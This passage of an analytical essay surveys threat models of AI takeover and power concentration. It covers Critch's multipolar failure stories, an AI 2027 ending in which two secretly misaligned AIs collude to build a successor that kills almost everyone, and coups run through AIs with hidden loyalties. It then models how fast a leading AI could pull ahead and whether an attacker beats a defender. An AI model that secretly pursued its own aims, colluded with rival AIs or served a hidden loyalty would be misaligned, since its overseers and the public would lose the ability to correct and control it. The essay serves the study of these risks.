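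People might also notice what was happening and slow AI down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a large assumption, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a change of government long before AIs ran everything, and any of these might interrupt it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that states compete too, so a country that held AI back would fear falling behind its rivals. The whole world might therefore have to slow down together, which would be much harder than passing a law in one country.

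The objection that seems most serious to me concerns obedient AIs.

If every AI did what its owner wanted, owners could tell their AIs to warn them about lost influence and to protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI could follow its instructions while the whole system drifted away from what people want, because owners who held back for everyone's sake would lose out to owners who didn't. People who own little could plausibly lose their influence this way. But those who own the AIs would keep a great deal of power, so the outcome might be rule by a few rich people rather than a system that no one controls.

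### Failure with no single cause

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

In the first story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software turns out to do almost all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who judge companies by their benefit to consumers cannot show any harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the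 companies and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

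Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, shutting down one harmful AI would achieve little if competition soon led to another replacing it. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual AIs.

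Nobody in these stories controls the world. The companies that use up the oxygen have no common plan, and neither did the cyanobacteria that produced it.

The disaster in Critch's stories depends on badly aligned AIs as well as competition. A company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could compete just as hard and still spend the profits as they wished, so it would have no obvious reason to ruin the planet they live on. But the companies in the stories have objectives that nobody fully understands, which they acquired when their software was first trained to be productive.

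Competition among obedient AIs could still do a lot of damage. A company may gain more from polluting than its own shareholders lose, because everyone shares the harm. Governments can tax or ban the pollution, but only while they are stronger than the companies.

### A deal between rival AIs

AIs could also agree among themselves to displace people. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has one ending in which the United States and China each rely on a superintelligent AI that secretly has its own aims. The two AIs arrange what looks like a peace treaty and use it as cover to design a joint successor, which both governments trust and which later kills almost everyone.

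In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives some reasons to take such a deal seriously. She expects every country's armed forces to come to depend wholly on AI for protection from other countries' AI. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, so if one is badly misaligned, its rival may be too. The two would not need to share a goal, because an AI that expected to get almost nothing under human rule might prefer controlling half the world to continuing to obey, whatever the other AI did with its half.

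To plot together, each AI would have to find out that the other was willing without alerting either government, and trust it not to cheat once people could no longer stop them. Governments could also try to divide the AIs, perhaps by promising a reward to the first one to reveal a plot.

If the deal worked, the two AIs' joint successor would be a singleton, even though neither AI could have taken over alone. A world that starts with two well-matched AIs could therefore still end up under single rule.

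*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that any of this will happen. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. A secret bargain between the AIs of two hostile powers depends on politics at least as much as on technology, so his technical record lends it only limited support.

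### Rule through obedient AI

In all these cases, people lose power to AIs that they cannot control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are more worried about AIs that a few people control very well. In a shorter post about the same work, Davidson and colleagues compare this with the usual story of AI takeover, in which a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. In their scenario, a small group controls the superhuman AI, and it seizes power for them.

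Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. The first is AI that is loyal to one leader. Today, a general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to take part, and in established democracies they seldom agree. Robots could replace the soldiers, and their loyalty would depend on how they were trained. They could help with a coup even if nobody had designed them for one. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so that the robots might obey an illegal order.

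The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the public while secretly working for one person. The head of an AI company might have the company's AIs build this loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until armies and ministries were using AIs that all secretly served the same person. This would be hard today because it would take a lot of technical work and many employees might notice. It would become much easier if AIs did the research and few people checked it. Researchers have already trained models that hide a harmful behaviour until a particular signal appears, though Davidson and colleagues consider the deception in such experiments basic and easy to find.

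The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If everyone had equally good AI, others could resist a small group that tried to seize power. But companies use new models internally for months before selling them, and they may never sell the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Access could narrow further within a company once AIs replaced its researchers, until only a few executives or officials could use the best system.

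Such a person could have an enormous staff of AIs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AIs were as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them. The range is wide because little is known about how much computation the brain does, but even 1 million is far more than the number of people in any past conspiracy.

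A few companies already make or control much of the necessary hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. These companies are still separate, and each needs the others, so the figures show a bottleneck in supply more than control by any one company.

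The three factors reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr. Reeves, whom the US government appoints in 2030 to run its only advanced AI project. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer to him, and fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work. He follows the advice of an AI that only he can use and makes every later system secretly loyal to him. The army's tests don't detect this loyalty, because his project is far ahead of everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

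A coup in one country would not by itself give anyone control of the world. But Davidson and colleagues think very fast AI progress could make the leading country dominant over all others, and whoever seized power there might then control the rest. They suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI.

### What a ruler would gain

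Rulers have always needed followers, who can refuse to obey. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes the resulting trade-off. A talented general wins wars but is also best placed to mount a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could use AI to escape this trade-off, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

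A dictator who uses AI to watch the police still needs police, and could end that dependence only by replacing them. With robots for soldiers and AIs for officials, a dictator could dismiss even close allies, and strikes and mass refusals to obey would lose most of their force. If the AIs simply did as they were told, they would be more like extra limbs than independent agents who could withhold their consent. The ruler would then have unilateral power on a scale that no organism has ever come close to.

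So the first single organism to control the world might be a human using AI. Tomasik contrasts organisms, which have never controlled the world, with AI, which might. That contrast would then be slightly misleading, because AI could remove the limits on a person as well as escape them itself.

Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem about the suspicious King Murdas, who kills his ministers and family and then has himself extended mechanically through his whole capital. Once king and kingdom are a single machine, nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to plot against him.

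Real rulers would have a similar problem. They could not check the work of millions of AIs themselves, so they would have to trust other AIs, or the engineers who maintain them, to do it. If the AIs were only pretending to be loyal, Davidson and colleagues write, a coup might succeed for a while until the AIs took power. A ruler who had replaced every follower with AIs would also have nobody left to warn them.

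Officials may resist long before that stage. China's Zero Trust system found thousands of corrupt officials by comparing government databases. But by 2019 several counties had stopped using it, according to the *South China Morning Post*, and some people involved blamed resistance from the officials it was meant to watch. A dictator needs current officials to help install the system that will replace them, and they have good reason to do it badly.

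*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) likewise argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, although many people see it as a way to make repression cheaper and more precise. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, so an AI learns from misleading information. These are good reasons to doubt that current dictators will soon do without followers, but weaker reasons to doubt that someone with robots and superintelligent AI would, because that person would need much less information about what people think.

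AI might also strengthen the public. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This would help voters choose better leaders and might expose some plots early, but it would do little against a leader who no longer needed votes.

Almost everyone, including most generals, executives and politicians, would lose if a few people took control of the world, so they have a strong common interest in preventing it. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that draw on this interest. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI would not affect every weapon. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and outside experts could test AIs for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader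 might remove many of these safeguards, but they think some would be hard for one person to remove.

A shared interest may not help much if people don't see the danger. Hadshar told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a few people could take control while elections continued. Voters would get richer and choose whichever candidate offered them the most, and no single event would prompt them to resist. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believed.

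This would still be an enormous change. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. A company would have to grow many times over before it could buy most of what mattered, and governments would have time to notice unless that growth was extremely fast.

### How likely rule by a few people is

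In November 2026, the research group Forethought published a rare attempt to put numbers on these possibilities. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written under the pseudonym nonplus (2026), gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding would put the chance of this outcome by that path at about 12%.

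Heads of government play a part in over half of that 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocratic state gets ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The essay sensibly explains that this figure is lower because the government of the company's home country would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

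The figures combine the author's gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about narrower questions. Breaking a large question into parts can reveal inconsistent beliefs, though it cannot supply missing evidence. Small changes in the estimates for the parts can also greatly change the result. If a route had four steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, its overall chance would be about 6%. At 60% for each step, it would be about 13%.

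The author says the ranges around the estimates are wide. Nardo's warning about political forecasts applies here, since most of the routes depend on what governments do. Their ranking is probably more useful than the numbers. It suggests that, if AIs turn out to be obedient, the people most likely to rule the world through them are those who already command a state.

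## How fast the first AI would pull ahead

An AI must get far ahead of all the others before it, or a person using it, can rule the world. The best systems today are at most a few months apart, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. A lead of a few months could matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast AI improves and whether that improvement speeds up.

### A simple model of a lead

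Let C stand for the capability of the leading AI, measured so that twice the C means twice the useful work. A simple model of its growth is

dC/dt = kC^(1+a)

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and a determines whether percentage growth speeds up or slows down as the AI gets better. A follower that goes through exactly the same stages L months later always stays L months behind, but the ratio between the two capabilities can change.

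When a is 0, capability rises by the same percentage every month, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays fixed. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months gives a ratio of 2^(L/D). A leader four months ahead is about 1.6 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

When a is below 0, percentage growth slows and the ratio shrinks towards 1. With a = −0.5, for example, capability grows with the square of the time since the start. One year after the leader starts, a leader four months ahead is 2.25 times as capable as the follower, and after four years only 1.19 times. The absolute gap is still widening then, but a follower with 84% of the leader's capability would be hard to dominate.

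When a is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio grows without limit. The formula then gives infinite capability at a definite future date. If the leader is T months from that date, the ratio is (1 + L/T)^(1/a). For a = 1 this is 1 + L/T, so a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable with four months left, 5 times as capable with one month left and about 18 times as capable with a week left.

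No real AI can become infinitely capable. Well before that date, it would run short of something that intelligence alone can't provide quickly, such as chips, electricity or the results of slow experiments. There is presumably also a limit to how much useful work any program can get out of a given chip. As an AI nears these limits, a falls below 0 and the follower starts to catch up, unless the leader has already stopped the follower. So even explosive growth gives the leader a large advantage only for a time.

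A one-off increase in the speed of progress can also turn a small advantage into a large one, even if *a* never rises above 0 afterwards. Suppose each project's capability doubles every six months until its AI is good enough to take over AI research, and every month after that. When the leader reaches that point, it is 1.6 times as capable as a follower four months behind. When the follower reaches it four months later, the leader has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable. Bostrom's example of a project that reaches the fast part first works the same way.

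Real rivals improve at different rates, and small differences add up. If one company doubles its AI's capability every five months and another every six, the ratio of the first AI's capability to the second's quadruples in five years, even if a is 0 for both. A company that is behind but improving faster will eventually overtake its rival.

### How many doublings fit into a lead

Millidge's condition for a single ruler follows from this arithmetic. The time an AI needs to double its capability must be much shorter than its lead. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's when a is 0.

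| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 16 | about 410 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 128 | about 38,000 |

To become ten times as capable as its nearest rival, an AI has to double its capability a little more than three times within its lead. Each doubling could take at most about five weeks if the lead is four months, or about two days if it is one week.

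Millidge doubts that AI could improve so quickly by current methods. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader four months ahead might finish one training run, or none, before its rival reached the leader's starting point. Early writers on the intelligence explosion could imagine doublings within hours because they assumed an AI would think about as fast as a processor runs. Today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments per second, and the larger ones are slower.

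This is a good reason to doubt a takeoff lasting days, but even a few training runs could produce many doublings, because one run might bring a very large improvement. Millidge also mentions quicker ways to improve an AI. Developers can rewrite the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work, without retraining the model. A future AI might also learn continuously, as people do. He isn't sure how far that could go, since people who try to improve their own thinking skills seem to gain little from it.

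### Whether improvement would speed itself up

The sign of *a* depends on the returns to research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a standard model in which research effort, I, improves the efficiency of software, A. The percentage growth of A is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easier ideas. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

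Until recently, people did most AI research, and the number of trained researchers grows slowly. If AIs did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers that could run, so I would grow in proportion to A. Substituting A for I gives the growth model above, with a = λ − β, so a is above 0 exactly when r is above 1.

Economists can estimate r from the past. In this model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. They imply that the amount halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows roughly three- to fourfold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r would be about 1.6 if research effort doubled annually,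 or about 0.8 if it quadrupled.

Nobody outside the companies has a good measure of that effort, which includes people of very different ability and the computing they use for experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed on the subject. They found that returns to software research may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but the evidence was not conclusive. Their estimate for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, was slightly below 1.

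Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also say the outcome depends on whether r is above 1, and they name computing power and training time as possible obstacles. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

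Growth need not be explosive at first when r is 1.2. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then a is 0.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling every six months, the formula would take more than seven years to diverge, and a follower four months behind would hardly notice the difference from steady growth. Starting from a doubling every month, it would diverge in about 15 months. The leader would be about 11 times as capable as a follower four months behind at the beginning, and about 73 times as capable halfway through those 15 months. The initial speed of automated research therefore matters at least as much as whether r is slightly above or below 1.

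Millidge leans towards diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply their training resources to get each further fixed reduction in a model's errors, and algorithms have improved at a fairly constant rate while the number of people working on them has grown fast. The evidence from algorithms is weaker than it looks, since steady progress from growing effort is compatible with r above or below 1. Millidge also notes, as evidence against diminishing returns, that computer chips improved exponentially for decades although, as far as he knows, the industry's workforce and investment did not grow exponentially throughout.

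*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary but says it suggests that an explosion driven by software alone is possible. That would break with recent history, in which progress has been rapid but mostly steady.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. They reviewed staffing and computing data and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in training computing does not explain this, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

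The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

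The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may just have been late in getting the gain OpenAI had already got from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Hardly anyone credited AI assistance for that, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

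The two explanations have different consequences for a lead. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, AI is already speeding up its own improvement, and this could continue. If a new training method caused it, each company gets the benefit once, and the lead changes hands when the next company catches up. METR's interviews and internal data make me think AI assistance explains a substantial part of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check how much because of the redactions.

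Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the finding implies for the feedback loop, which requires better AI to produce more research labour, more labour to increase total research effort, and more effort to produce better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did, because the amount of useful AI labour rose quickly while general capability advanced by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He revised the other two links upwards only a little. Anyone who doubts that AI did the work needs another explanation for the faster progress, such as a given amount of effort now achieving more. Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

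Others are more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of that by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AIs in 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

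### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works, and many experiments use large numbers of chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

There is already some evidence that something other than writing code limits progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimates that the company's overall pace has only about doubled. Some of the extra code is probably less valuable than the old code, though that may not explain the whole difference.

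Davidson thinks METR's finding is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The finding does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which he still finds plausible. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

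Economists have used data from AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that the two looked like good substitutes under one way of modelling the data. When they allowed for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the most advanced AI models, the two looked like strict complements, so that more of one would be nearly useless without more of the other. Both approaches are reasonable, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

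Some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Past gains from such methods depended partly on growing computing power, so they may exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is less definite, and treats such methods as part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on other assumptions.

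In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

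These statements are compatible because training the finished model takes only part of the computing a company uses. The experiments needed to learn how to train it well might take far more than the final run. If so, Kaplan's figures show that a small amount of computing can produce a strong model once the method is known, but not how much computing it takes to find the method.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress may speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

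Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. An AI that improved only as fast as the world could make chips would gain little from a four-month lead. Its rivals could buy chips too, unless it outbid them or kept them from buying.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

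The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale has no natural zero, so a 3% higher score doesn't mean a model is 3% more capable, but dividing the gap between two models' scores by the rate of increase gives a rough lead in months.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the index with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release on November 9. That five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), who tested both models for Epoch AI on its staff's work, also puts them at the top of the index.

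| Comparison | Scores | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | 169 and 168 | Under 1 month |
| The same two over Google's Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 169 and 166 | 2.6 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over the previous best, November 9 | 174 and 169 | 4.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Roughly level | About zero |
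| Best closed models over the best open-weight model, cybersecurity only | 171 and 160 | 6 to 7 months |

OpenAI must have been developing its model long before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it did not do four months of work in eight days. Companies release models at intervals, so the gap between them on any particular day depends partly on which one released a model most recently.

The scores are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three fewer than in October. A revision of that size corresponds to about two and a half months, which is longer than the lead of many first-placed models.

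A lead in one field does not carry over to all the others. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. For a company trying to pull ahead, a model's skill at AI research matters most, and a general score may not measure it well.

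Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the estimate also gives some idea of how far behind Chinese developers are. But it covers only one field, and some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests. The lag in practical work may be longer. When Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, while the best closed models did those fairly well.

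If capability doubles every six months at today's pace, a follower seven months behind would still have nearly half of the leader's capability. With monthly doublings, the follower would have less than 1%.

### How a lead leaks away

A rival does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. When it learns what the leader knows, its lag shrinks at once, whatever the value of a.

Rivals used to learn each other's methods mainly from published papers, as with the transformer. Companies now publish less but still release some information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text because he wanted developers to have a common measure for safety limits. He conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with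 Anthropic's figures. Rivals can see from such figures how far a company has got, but they get only hints about how it got there.

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. A researcher who leaves cannot legally take the code, but knowing which of a hundred ideas worked can save a competitor months of experiments. Less knowledge may spread this way if AIs do most of the research, because AIs cannot leave for a competitor and fewer people will understand the whole method.

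Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than discovering how to build the stronger model, and any customer can try it unless the company detects and blocks it. It only works on models that outsiders can use, so a company could stop it completely by keeping its best model private. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal.

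Theft can have the largest effect on the lead. In their later forecast, Lifland and colleagues write that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace human AI researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief with the weights would have the model immediately, but one with only the recipe would still have to train it. Training currently takes months, so a stolen recipe would help a rival that was a year behind much more than one that was four months behind. Either way, the leader would keep improving after the theft. If the leader's capability doubled every month, a thief who stole the weights and made no further progress would be at half the leader's level a month later.

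A leaked method is more useful if many developers have enough computers to apply it. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, finds Kaplan's figures worrying for this reason. Proposed international agreements often rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and a model that needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations might not require a cluster large enough to be monitored. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more. The figures still suggest that a lead based on better methods would be easier to lose than one based on more chips.

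### What a close race now leaves open

Public scores only cover models that outsiders can test, and the gap between two companies' unreleased models could be very different from the gap between their products. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the acceleration is clear when Anthropic's internal models are included. Nostalgebraist disagrees and thinks the public scores also show the change at Anthropic.

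Anthropic says that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The figures on research and computing power would help outsiders estimate a hidden lead, because a company that moved most of its chips from serving customers to research might pull away without releasing anything. The company would lose income, so it could not continue for long unless investors or a government paid.

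The companies in the present race also still rely on human researchers, with AIs helping them. Once the leader's AIs can do nearly all the research, it would no longer have to wait for its human staff, but a company slightly behind would. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. If so, the same lag that leaves a rival with two thirds of the leader's capability today could soon leave it with a small fraction.

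A very close race would still make pulling ahead much harder. If two companies automated AI research eight days apart and capability then doubled every month, the leader would be only about 20% more capable than the follower. If the companies' public products had concealed a real gap of four months, the leader would be 16 times as capable.

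## How large a lead would be enough

To take control, even an AI 16 times as capable as its nearest rival would have to turn that capability into an attack before the rival could protect itself. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, models this contest. The model measures everything in time, so more computing power or intelligence matters only if it makes an attack or a defence quicker.

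### Lag, attack and defence

The model uses four periods of time. Takeoff time, TT, runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff usually means the rise to far beyond human ability, but here it can end before the AI is superintelligent. Attack time, AT, is how long the AI then needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and defence time, DT, is how long it needs to make itself safe from one. Lag time, LT, is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.

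The leader can attack TT + AT after it comes into existence. The follower's defence is ready LT + TT + DT after that same moment. So the leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

TT appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

Under this rule, it does not matter whether takeoff lasts a day or a decade, assuming both AIs take equally long.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 14, and day 0 is the day the leader finishes its takeoff. If both takeoffs last equally long, the follower is safe on day 24, six days before the attack, and the world has several powers. If the follower's takeoff lasted 10 days longer than the leader's, its defence would be ready on day 34, four days too late. With equal takeoffs but a lag of 90 days, the defence would be ready on day 100, but the attack would come 60 days before the follower finished its takeoff, leaving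 a single winner.

If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even if its lead is only an hour. The leader also wins if its lead is longer than the time an attack takes, however quickly the follower could have defended itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lead to last months and attack and defence to take only days. With their example probabilities, this person should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

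Nobody knows the real values, but the same rule works with probabilities. Suppose attack time, defence time and lag follow independent normal distributions, with means of 30, 15 and 20 days and standard deviations of 10, 5 and 10 days. The leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, then has a mean of 5 days (20 + 15 − 30) and a standard deviation of 15 days (the square root of 10² + 5² + 10²). The chance that it is above zero is about 63%. Changing only the average lag alters this chance a great deal.

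| Average lag | Average margin | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −10 days | 25% |
| 20 days | 5 days | 63% |
| 35 days | 20 days | 91% |
| 50 days | 35 days | 99% |

Attack and defence times are probably not independent, because whatever makes an AI quick to attack should also make it quick to defend. But a correlation of 0.8 between them would raise the 63% only to 66%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look to computer security for evidence about real attack and defence times. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. If the attacker finds one at random and the defender repairs one at random, the chance that they chose the same flaw is only 1%, so the attack nearly always works. But a defender who repaired all 100 would be safe however hard the attacker looked. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and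 defenders may have it when both invest a lot.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that defence may well take longer than attack. Their evidence concerns software and gives little indication of how long an AI would need to overcome an army or a submarine fleet. Even for software, a very capable defender might find every flaw quickly and still need months to get the repairs installed.

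### When attacking is a gamble

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh its chances. Let p be its estimate of the chance of success, and let W, F and N be the values it places on winning, on attacking and failing, and on not attacking. It attacks if

pW + (1 − p)F > N

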